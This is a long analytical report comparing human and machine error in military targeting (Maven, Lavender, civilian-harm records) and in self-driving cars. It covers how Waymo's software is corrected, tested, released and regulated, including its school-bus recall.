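Comparing people and machines would also require knowing which strikes involved software. On the night of February 2, 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A senior technology official at Centcom said machine learning had helped to find the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. A military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, then that the military had "no way of knowing",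 according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they don't examine the targeting technology.

Often nobody establishes the truth about a target. Police can examine a crashed car, but a strike may destroy the evidence of who was in a building, and the building may be in territory the attacker can't enter. The US military had reliable figures for civilian casualties in Afghanistan only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, according to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a review by JCOA, a division of the US Joint Staff. Larry Lewis wrote this review and co-wrote the CNA study, so the two aren't independent.

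The military that carries out a strike usually also counts the civilian casualties. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, describe American strikes at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, after which the ground unit that ordered the attack also assessed the civilian casualties. After the incident became public, Centcom counted 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead and did not classify another 60 people as civilians.

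### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

The main public comparison between Maven and people is of how well they recognise objects in images. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain, where weather can abruptly change the landscape, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hinder it.

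On those figures, Maven made two and a half times as many mistakes as the analysts, but it would not necessarily cause wrongful strikes in the same proportion. An accuracy figure can combine two kinds of mistake, missing a tank and mistaking a tractor for a tank, and the second is far more dangerous to civilians. An old record led to the Minab strike, and even perfect object recognition would not have updated it.

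The figures are also old, the software has changed since, and no newer comparison appears to be public. In 2023 the official whose directorate oversaw Maven said its detection performance was classified, according to Via Satellite (2023). His agency's director said Maven had made target locations more accurate. The director has also claimed that a 20-person team using Maven and Palantir's software outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the smaller team made fewer mistakes or just produced more targets.

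### How an accurate classifier can flag mostly civilians

Publishing an accuracy figure would not be enough, because the risk to civilians also depends on how rare combatants are. Suppose that a program assesses a million people, of whom 2% are combatants. It finds 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
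| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 67,000 people flagged, 49,000 are civilians, or 73%. Civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to 1, so 5% of the civilians is a much larger group than 90% of the combatants. In general:

**civilian share of those flagged = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]**

Here b is the proportion of combatants in the population (the base rate), s is the proportion of combatants the program finds, and f is the proportion of civilians it wrongly flags.

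The program's makers could truthfully call it 94.9% accurate because it classifies 949,000 people correctly, but 931,000 of those are civilians it did not flag. A program that flagged nobody would be useless, yet it would be 98% accurate.

Testing the program on equal numbers of combatants and civilians would also hide the problem. With 500 of each, it would flag 450 combatants and 25 civilians, so only about 5% of the people flagged would be civilians. To get the civilian share of flagged people down to 10% in the full population, its makers would have to cut the proportion of civilians it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.2%.

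### The 10% error reported for Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli program that rates people as suspected militants. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had selected and judged that 90% of the selections were correct. The army then approved sweeping use of the program, about two weeks into the war in Gaza. The Israeli military denies using AI to incriminate targets, and the check has never been open to outside review.

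Staff sampled people the program had already flagged, so the 10% already takes the base rate into account and corresponds to the 73% in the invented example. If that rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked, about 3,700 were marked by mistake.

Sampling error alone means that a 10% error rate in a sample of 300 could reflect a true rate between about 7% and 14%. The definition of an error is a bigger problem. The officers counted someone as an error if he did not belong to Hamas's military wing, but a source who worked with Lavender's developers said the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the officers checking the sample used the term as loosely, they would have counted some civilians as correct targets. The 10% also excludes relatives and neighbours killed in the same strikes, because Lavender had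 not selected them.

The error rate may not have stayed at 10%. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. That would normally bring in more people who only slightly resembled known militants. The same officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man. That check could not catch a male civilian flagged by mistake.

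Before the war, officers cross-checked evidence on each person, which took much longer. Nobody has published an error rate for that process, so even an accurate error rate for Lavender could not show whether the program was worse than people.

### What American files show about human targeting

The best evidence on human targeting comes from the US military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and early 2018, mostly before Maven was in use. Azmat Khan, the reporter who co-wrote *“Mistakes” in War*, sued to obtain them. In more than 200 cases the military accepted that a strike probably harmed civilians, and in about 1,100 it did not. The New York Times compared these assessments with what its reporters found on the ground.

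| Share of incidents | In cases the military accepted | At sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% | 17% |
| Failure to detect civilians | About 20% | 37% |
| Child killed or injured | 27% | 62% |

The reporters also verified nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. The percentages are shares of incidents that harmed civilians, and nobody knows what share of all strikes those incidents represent. Comparing the 17% with Lavender's 10% therefore doesn't show that people did worse. The reporters could also reach only some sites, which may not be typical.

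The files are more useful for showing how people go wrong. In September 2015, staff mistook two homes in Mosul for an Islamic State coordination centre, partly because men outside opened and closed a gate for arriving cars. Hathaway and Khan recount that the staff saw no weapons but discounted this because the group tended to hide them. The strike killed four civilians. In Ramadi that November, according to The New York Times, American forces attacked a building after seeing a man drag in an "unknown heavy object" that was in fact a child.

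Software might spot a child whom human analysts miss. But if engineers train it on old labels from analysts who mistook an ordinary house for a command centre, it may well learn to repeat their mistake.

### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. As evidence of how soldiers behave, he cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

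Arkin's main argument is that a robot doesn't need to shoot first. A soldier risks death by waiting to find out whether an approaching driver is a bomber, whereas a robot risks only being destroyed. He also argues that a robot wouldn't take revenge for a dead friend or disregard evidence in a panic, an error he thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner. He has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack violating rules drawn from the laws of war. He would limit such weapons to narrow tasks alongside soldiers, and he has supported a moratorium until they meet legal standards.

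The US military's Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis (JCOA) division found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, often because troops acting in self-defence misread behaviour such as digging beside a road. In Iraq, shootings at checkpoints and from convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. Lewis and Ilachinski report that troops tended to fire on apparent threats from much farther away than self-defence required.

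Soldiers can also learn to wait before firing. After commanders in Afghanistan changed their guidance and training in 2009, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, and neither missions nor the troops' own safety appeared to suffer. A robot guarding soldiers can't wait indefinitely, because delay puts them at risk, so someone still has to decide how much danger the soldiers should accept to protect a stranger who may be harmless.

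People can misidentify a target even when the operator is in no danger. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. Analysts had mistaken ordinary actions, such as carefully loading a package into a car, for signs of a bomb plot.

A lack of emotion may also remove a restraint. One of +972 Magazine's sources made nearly the same argument as Arkin, saying that he trusted a statistical system more than a grieving soldier. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

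### Deception, unfamiliar places and proportionality

Arkin's case is weaker when an enemy tries to fool the machine. During the 2003 invasion, Iraqi forces misused the Red Crescent symbol and put military equipment in protected places, according to JCOA. If a weapon never attacks anything marked with that symbol, the enemy can paint the symbol on a missile launcher. A weapon that sometimes attacks marked vehicles has to distinguish real ambulances from false ones. Such tricks fool people too, but an enemy who discovers a trick that fools one copy of a program can use it against every copy.

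Unfamiliar conditions are another difficulty, as Maven's reported drop in accuracy in the desert suggests. Vehicles, clothes and customs may differ from those in the war a program was trained on. People don't always adapt well either, and JCOA found little sign that lessons from checkpoint shootings in Iraq had reached Afghanistan. But a person may realise that a place is strange and ask for help. Software can do the same only if it estimates its uncertainty well, which is hardest with data unlike its training data.

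Proportionality may be the hardest problem. The law prohibits attacks that would cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and one of Arkin's main critics, objects that nobody has a way to measure this. Lavender's users said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A program could apply that limit exactly, but that would not make the limit lawful.

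People can also get around a decision to delay a strike. In March 2017, American planners postponed a strike on a house in Iraq after seeing three children on the roof. The next day they reclassified the house from sleeping quarters for fighters to a weapons factory, a more valuable target that they could attack without higher approval. Reporters later found that the strike had killed 12 civilians and saw no evidence of an Islamic State target there. A wish to attack quickly would not influence an autonomous weapon, but the weapon might still strike if people labelled the house a weapons factory.

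### A test that could decide between them

A useful test would give software and experienced targeting teams the same cases, with the same evidence and a realistic amount of time. An independent body would need to know the truth about each case, perhaps by staging some with actors and taking others from strikes that investigators had examined on the ground. Civilians should be as common in the test cases as in a real war. Some cases should come from places not covered in the software's training data. A separate team should try to deceive both the software and the human teams, then try again after learning what worked.

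The examiners would count wrongful attacks and missed combatants separately, because a weapon that never fired would kill no civilians but would miss every combatant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 4%, they would need about 6,700 separate cases each for humans and machines.

A comparison of human and machine error should include a third group, people who choose targets with software that warns them of mistakes. In CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, Lewis and Ilachinski draw on more than 2,000 incidents to identify 12 ways in which strikes harm civilians, and claim that AI could at least partly reduce all of them. Software might, for example, alert a team that has started following the wrong car. These uses are still proposals, and Lewis and Ilachinski saw no sign of armed forces seeking tools primarily to protect civilians.

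The results would strongly support Arkin if the software still made fewer wrongful attacks than both human groups in unfamiliar places and against deception, without missing more combatants. If its advantage disappeared once the enemy adapted, his critics would have strong evidence instead. The examiners could then run the software alongside real operations without letting it fire, and investigate a random sample of its choices.

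Proportionality would need a different test, because there is no correct answer to score against. Examiners could ask commanders and military lawyers to judge the same cases separately. If they largely agreed, the software's choices could be compared with theirs. If they didn't, no error rate would show whether the machine judged proportionality better than a person.

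## How software is changed after a bad decision, and how a fix is tested

After a machine makes a bad decision, its makers usually try to correct the software in seven steps: they notice the event, replay it from recorded data, find the cause, choose a change, test it, release it in stages and watch the results. Car companies have published more about this work than armed forces have, and much of the public information comes from Waymo.

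### Noticing the event and replaying it

A crash is easy to notice because the car's sensors register the impact. A bad decision that harms nobody is harder to find, since the software rated that action the best available. Waymo uses a separate program, the Critic, to search driving logs and flag poor behaviour. Complaints from passengers, schools and police can reveal mistakes that such a program wasn't built to recognise.

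Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), all nine of them Waymo employees, explain in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* how the company sorts the bugs it finds. Staff rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, so a car passing a stopped school bus can count as a serious failure even if no children are nearby. Staff also consider the bug's cause, its effect on the rest of the system and whether it is new.

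Engineers can feed the recorded sensor data back into the version of the software the car was running. If the recording is complete, they can see what the car detected, where it predicted people would go and which path it selected. Investigators of the Uber crash used the car's data to show that its software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

A replay is accurate only until the software does something different. If a corrected car brakes half a second earlier, the recording no longer shows what its cameras would have seen or how the driver behind would have reacted, so engineers have to simulate what happens from then on.

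### Why the cause can stay hidden

In hand-written software, an engineer can often trace a bad decision to a particular line of code, which somebody wrote for a reason. A learned network's behaviour comes instead from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together until the network's outputs fit its examples. An engineer can replay a decision and see every calculation the network made, but not why training produced those weights.

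Suppose a car drives past a stopped school bus, and the log shows that the software recognised the bus but gave only a 3% probability that a child would cross. Perhaps the training data contained few children on that kind of road, or the network had learned to associate children with a bus's flashing lights, which low sun made hard to see.

Engineers can test these guesses by changing one thing at a time. If they brighten the lights in the recorded images and the probability jumps to 40%, the lights mattered in that scene, but they may not matter in another where the bus is at a different angle or half hidden by a truck. If the engineers settle on the wrong explanation, they may collect thousands of images of buses in low sun without fixing the real fault.

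The cause of a bad decision is easier to find when the software produces intermediate results that people can read. Exponent could trace the Cruise dragging to the software misclassifying the collision as a side impact, because the software had classified the collision before choosing how to respond.

### Six ways to change the system

| Change | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Add a written rule over the learned part | People can read it and test it directly | It acts on wrong information from the learned part |
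| Retrain on new examples | It can improve behaviour in similar scenes that nobody listed | It makes something else worse |
| Edit the model directly | It is quick and needs few examples | It changes too little or too much |
| Narrow the operating limits | It works before anyone knows the cause | The car doesn't recognise that it has reached a limit |
| Return to the previous version | That version has a track record | Old faults come back |
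| Withdraw the system | The machine can't repeat the decision | People lose any benefit it provided |

A written rule might forbid the car to pass a school bus whose stop arm is out, but the rule works only if the car's learned software correctly detects the bus and the extended arm. Later software changes can also cause problems with a rule, as happened with Waymo's rule against blocking priority vehicles when a new release altered the predictions that the rule relied on.

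Waymo's published method relies mainly on retraining. After the Critic flags an event, Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and trains the software on them. The retrained software may then handle a bus on a hill or in fog without an engineer having written a rule for either, but engineers have less control over what else changes.

Editing means altering selected weights to change one behaviour without retraining the whole model. Researchers have mostly tried it on language models, for example to replace an outdated fact. A single weight usually contributes to many behaviours, so an edit may affect cases nobody thought to check. The edit may also work only on the example the engineers used. Waymo doesn't mention this method in its account of how it improves its cars.

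A company whose cars mishandle floods might exclude heavy rain from their operating limits, but a storm can still begin during a trip. The car then has to reach a safe place using the same sensors and software that had trouble with the water.

Returning to the previous version makes most sense when the latest update introduced the fault. But if that update also removed ten other dangerous behaviours, reversing it could do more harm than good. Withdrawing the cars completely would also cause harm if they crash less than the people who would drive instead, although nobody could identify who was harmed.

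### Updates that break what used to work

Machine-learning researchers use "negative flip" for a case that the software got right before an update and gets wrong after it, and "positive flip" for a case that the update fixes. The change in average accuracy shows only the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips, as in this invented example with 1,000 test cases.

| | Update A | Update B |
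|---|---|---|
| Right before the update | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong cases fixed | 50 | 130 |
| Right cases broken | 0 | 80 |
| Right after the update | 850 | 850 |

Suppose two updates, A and B, both raise a driving system's accuracy from 80% to 85% on the same 1,000 test cases, but B gets 80 of the 800 cases that used to work wrong. If those 80 cases all involve children near buses, B could be far more dangerous than the version it replaces.

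Bansal and colleagues used the same improvement in accuracy, from 80% to 85%, in an experiment for *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). People worked with an AI adviser for 150 rounds, and the researchers updated it halfway through, after the participants had learned when to trust it. If the new version made mistakes where the old one had been reliable, the team did worse, even though the AI was more accurate. A safety driver who knows a car's old weaknesses could similarly miss new ones after an update.

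For image recognition, Yan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). They penalise the new model for its own errors and also for departing from the old model where the old model was right. One version of the penalty is:

**total penalty = E + λ × Σ (α + βcᵢ)dᵢ**

Here E measures the new model's errors, dᵢ is the distance between the two models' outputs on example i, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 if it didn't. α makes the new model imitate the old one on every example, β adds weight to the examples the old model got right, and λ sets how much this imitation counts compared with E. If α and λ are too high, the new model will also copy the old one's mistakes.

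The penalty applies only to examples in the training data, so it guarantees nothing about other cases. It also targets only one kind of regression. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that Yan's method was not designed to stop a new model from becoming less robust, and so possibly easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs.

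Negative flips are still common. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined real updates to small, openly available language models. In five updates within the same model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems counted, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8%. In another test, an old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

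Some of these flips may be due to chance, because the researchers recorded only one answer from each version, and a model can be almost equally likely to give either of two answers. The sets of programming problems were also small. Still, the results make it hard to assume that an update is safer because its average score is better.

To catch negative flips, the cases an update breaks, engineers would have to retest more than the cases in which the old model was least confident. Sheng and Lu checked how often low confidence would correctly rank a broken case as riskier than one that still worked. It did so 74% to 84% of the time on a multiple-choice exam, but only 44% to 64% of the time on HumanEval, where guessing would achieve 50%. Ricci and colleagues, in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), also warn that even confident, correct answers can flip. They say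 flips are most likely when an update teaches a model new categories, which is the kind of update a car needs if it has never learned to recognise some kind of vehicle.

Changing one component can also break cases that used to work, as it did in Waymo's school-bus fault. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies what happens when engineers replace the search component that finds documents for a language model. The new system can fail on some questions that the old one handled well, even if the new component is better on average.

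One alternative is to keep both the old and new models and choose between their answers case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) includes this approach in its survey of remedies. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. The old model got wrong some cases that the new one would have got right, so only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear benefit, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. A car would also have to run both models at once and choose between them in milliseconds.

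These studies don't measure how often robotaxi updates cause regressions. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo compares each release's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases and sets minimum scores for groups of simulated scenarios. Because it grades each group as a whole, an improvement in one scenario could offset a failure in another. But Waymo also investigates individual bugs, and it has sometimes blocked a release because of a single event.

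### Forgetting during retraining

Retraining can cause negative flips, where a model fails on cases it used to get right, because it forgets some of what it learned. If engineers retrained a car's model only on flooded roads, the process would adjust any weight if doing so reduced errors on floods, including weights the car needs for dealing with cyclists. With no cyclists in the new examples, the process wouldn't detect any new errors with them. Engineers usually mix old examples with the new ones to reduce this risk, which works best for situations common enough to be included.

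Researchers disagree about how to tell when a model is forgetting. Sheng and Lu recount that Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found forgetting was closely related to how far retraining had shifted a model's output probabilities, while Chen and colleagues (2025) found that measure inconsistent and of limited use. Jin and Ren have tried to predict which examples a model will forget, using links between those examples and the newly learned ones. Their method needs data from repeated retraining runs, so it can't be applied directly to an update that arrives already finished.

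### How many clean encounters prove a fix

Suppose that the old software wrongly passed one stopped school bus in every 1,000, and that the new software has met n buses without a mistake. If the fix did nothing, the probability of that clean record would be:

**P = (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ**

| Encounters without a mistake | Chance of this if the fix did nothing |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

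If software makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, a fix that does nothing still has more than a one-in-three chance of passing a test of 1,000 encounters without an error. A company needs about 3,000 error-free encounters to be 95% confident that the error rate has fallen. As with fatal crashes, the number needed is about three divided by the rate, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free encounters.

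If the software made one mistake during the test, the company would need about 4,700 encounters, instead of 3,000, to be equally confident that the error rate was below 1 in 1,000. A useful fix can also fail the test. A fix that halved the error rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a mistake, and one that cut it by 90% would still fail about a quarter of the time.

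How long this takes depends on how often the situation arises. If a fleet encountered 200 stopped school buses each school day, it would reach 3,000 encounters in three weeks, but 300,000 would take more than eight school years. Flooded roads are rarer, so a fleet might never encounter even 3,000.

The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent and representative. Passing the same bus stop correctly every morning for a year is weak evidence that a car will respond correctly to a bus on an unfamiliar road at dusk. Strictly, the count should start again with every release, since any update could bring the fault back. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo combines test data on a new release with still-relevant road data from earlier versions. This is practical, but someone has to judge whether the older data still apply.

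### What simulation adds and assumes

Simulation can supply the missing encounters. Engineers can take one recorded scene and vary the bus's position, the light, the weather and the moment a child steps out, then run the software through all the variations overnight without endangering anyone. They can also run the old and new versions on identical scenes to find the negative flips, which are cases the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

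By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and its software had driven billions of virtual miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026). Waymo's simulator can change the weather or time of day in a real scene from a written instruction, then generate the camera images and lidar readings the car would receive.

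But 300,000 clean encounters in a simulator establish an error rate in the simulator. The rate on the road is:

**road rate = (1 − u) × s + u × m**

Here u is the share of real encounters that differ in some important way from anything in the simulator, s is the error rate in situations the simulator represents well, and m is the error rate in those it doesn't. Suppose s is zero, the simulator misrepresents 1% of real school-bus stops, and the car gets one in ten of those wrong. The error rate on the road is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, the same as at the start of the example, and running more simulations wouldn't reveal the problem.

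To keep u small, simulated sensors have to react as real ones would, for example to light reflected off water, and simulated people have to behave like real people, including when the car does something unusual. The simulator also has to include strange scenes. If it had been built on Uber's assumption that people cross only at crosswalks, it would have passed the software in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

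Waymo adapts its driver, simulator and Critic from one underlying model and presents this as an advantage, because an improvement to that model can benefit all three. The three could also share the model's errors. If the model represented floodwater incorrectly, the simulator might draw it wrongly, the car might handle that wrong version well, and the Critic might not detect a problem. Waymo has said that no amount of simulation or test driving can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when driving autonomously, so its real driving serves as a separate check.

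### Releasing a fix and watching it

At Waymo, according to Favarò and colleagues, the specialists responsible for each testing method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board decides whether and how to release the software. It can begin with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage, send fewer cars to cities where the software is less proven, or leave out conditions such as dense fog. The paper doesn't give the targets a release has to meet, and Waymo makes all these decisions internally.

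A staged release gives a company time to react. Suppose 3,000 cars each meet one stopped school bus a day, and an update gets one bus in 1,000 wrong. If every car has the update, there will be about three violations a day, and about six more if the company needs two days to identify the problem and stop. If only 150 cars have it, there will be about one violation a week, and probably none during those two days. But the company will wait longer for its first warning.

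Releasing an update in stages is harder to justify when it corrects a known danger, because the cars that haven't received it still have the fault. A company can reduce this risk by tightening those cars' operating limits until they get the update.

After release, Waymo's field safety staff monitor the fleet for new risks and can suspend all or part of the service. They also compare the cars' behaviour with the predictions used to approve the release. If the cars do worse than the simulator predicted, the simulator may need correcting too.

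### Correcting a person

A driver who passes a stopped school bus may get a fine, a compulsory course or a suspended licence. For software, retraining is roughly like the course, narrower operating limits are like a licence restricted to daytime, and withdrawal from use is like losing the licence. People can also respond to the threat of punishment. That threat has no effect on a car's software, though it may affect the company that makes it.

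People learn a new rule much more easily than software does. Someone told to stop for school buses can usually apply the rule to buses of any shape, in any weather, without seeing thousands of examples or forgetting how to watch for cyclists. But most drivers who break the rule already know it. They are distracted, in a hurry or willing to take the risk, and a driving course may not change that.

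Trials offer little evidence that further training prevents crashes among licensed drivers. Cochrane's *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* reviews 24 randomised trials of courses for licensed drivers, 20 of them on remedial courses for drivers with poor records. In the 15 trials that reported crashes, drivers who took a course had 2% fewer crashes than those who didn't (95% confidence interval from 4% fewer to 1% more). They also committed 4% fewer traffic offences, but the reviewers suspect this may be due to bias in the trials.

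The reviewers judged that they could rule out even modest benefits, because some outcomes had data from close to 300,000 participants. However, the 24 trials were of poor quality, and all but one took place in the US. The last search for studies was in October 2005. The review doesn't cover fines or licence suspensions, and it doesn't show that beginners learn nothing from lessons.

Courts and licensing authorities have to accept much weaker evidence that a driver has improved than a software fix needs. A driver who met one stopped school bus every school day would take almost 17 years to meet 3,000. The standard for drivers is lower partly because a mistake about one driver affects only the people that driver meets, rather than every car in a fleet.

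### What regulators require after an update

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mainly investigates defects once the vehicles are on the road (Consumer Reports, 2026). A company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify owners and provide a remedy. It doesn't need NHTSA's approval before installing new driving software, and an update that isn't meant to correct a safety defect doesn't require a recall, even if it changes how the car drives.

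NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes. In 2026 it asked to continue this for another three years with "streamlined" requirements. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the miles driven and whether a car had gone outside its operating limits.

Many other countries, including those of the European Union, approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A software update could then change an approved car in ways the authority never examined. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, therefore requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates. They must check whether each update affects the existing approval, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*. They must also be able to identify which software versions an approved vehicle is running.

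Other requirements concern installation. The car must have enough power to complete the update, and if the update fails, the system must restore the car to working order, according to slides by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021). These rules can prevent a botched installation, but the car can still drive badly after an update is installed correctly.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. Manufacturers will need audited safety management throughout a system's life, credible test methods, continuous monitoring after release, and equipment in each car to record safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

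The rules rely on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports notes that a company has to keep this argument valid as its software changes. Simulation can be part of the evidence if the company understands the simulation's limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposed amendment that would require manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limitations.

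The forum adopted the rules under two international agreements. Draft UN Regulation 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles in advance, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027. The US, Canada and China voted for the same rules under the other agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept one another's approvals.

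That vote doesn't change American law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley wrote that the US would almost certainly not adopt the text as its own regulations, though the text might still influence them. Consumer Reports worries that without independent checks, an American safety case could become mere paperwork, with the manufacturer alone deciding that its cars are safe.

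It is also unclear how large a software change has to be before an authority must review the system again. In May 2026 the UN working group still listed "system updates and thresholds" as a topic to discuss. The January 2026 draft that Sidley examined set no numerical performance requirements, so a regulator following it would have to decide case by case whether 1,000 clean encounters, or 300,000, were enough.

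## What happened when robotaxi software was corrected

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls over how its robotaxis drive. Two concerned freeway construction zones, and the others concerned school buses, flooded roads and junctions where police direct traffic. A company has to explain each recall to NHTSA in writing, so the public record of how Waymo corrects its fleet is unusually detailed. Installing new software on every car was much easier than stopping the cars from repeating a mistake.

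### How the school-bus fault arose

The school-bus fault came from an ordinary update that Waymo released on August 20, 2025. Most of the fleet was probably running it by mid-September. The update changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and this triggered an older rule against blocking priority vehicles. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

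Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, according to its recall report to NHTSA. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, and it is unclear whether the two are the same event. When NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, it considered other such incidents highly likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

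That month, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing stopped buses more often. On October 30 a company safety committee decided on a hotfix, an urgent change made before the next regular release. The hotfix reversed the priorities, so that a car would stay still for a school bus even if the car seemed to be blocking another vehicle. Waymo tested the hotfix and installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17.

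On November 24, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and planned to file a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided to file one on December 2, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses. All 3,067 cars already had the new software by then, so the recall changed nothing on the road, but it put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a formal remedy to check.

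### Violations after the hotfix

Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But by late November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

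Those five violations are weak evidence against the hotfix, because Waymo only began installing it on November 5 and some of the cars may still have been running the old version. The district described another violation, on December 1, in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. That violation is stronger evidence, because every car had the hotfix by then.

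The violation on January 12, 2026, had a different cause. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, while three other cars drove past, according to the NTSB. A remote worker then wrongly told it that the bus's signals weren't active. The hotfix had settled which of two goals took priority, but here the car acted on wrong information. Preventing a repeat might take better recognition of bus signals, better-trained remote staff, or a rule that keeps the car waiting if its own cameras show an extended stop arm.

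The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23. It aims to recommend ways to prevent such incidents, but its final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. School districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides while pupils were travelling to and from school (Education Week, 2026). Restricting the cars' hours in this way would not have required anyone to find the remaining causes first.

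On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, and that it would look for their causes, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

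This alone does not show that the hotfix failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it, and the following year included roughly 35 weeks of school. If the incidents had occurred at the same weekly rate throughout, about 80% of them would have come after the hotfix.

| Share of incidents after the hotfix | What it would imply about the weekly rate |
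|---|---|
| 55% | It fell by about two-thirds |
| 80% | It stayed the same |
| 90% | It more than doubled |

Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled by mid-2026, so even the last row could mean the rate per mile hardly changed. But all three rows assume that NHTSA kept collecting reports until November 2026. If most of its reports date from before February, when schools had been open for only a few weeks since the hotfix, a majority after the hotfix would be much worse news for Waymo. NHTSA concealed the total number of incidents in its public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't work out which interpretation is right.

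Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging because the period includes around 20 weeks of school. However, police don't issue a citation for every violation, and they issued none for the first known case in September 2025. Waymo's statement also implies that citations continued for about four months after the hotfix, so a later change might explain why they stopped. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

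### Freeway construction zones

In the freeway case, Waymo changed its software and temporarily limited where its cars could go. It has reported to NHTSA 24 incidents in 2026 in which its cars entered closed ramps or lanes.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix. | It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. |
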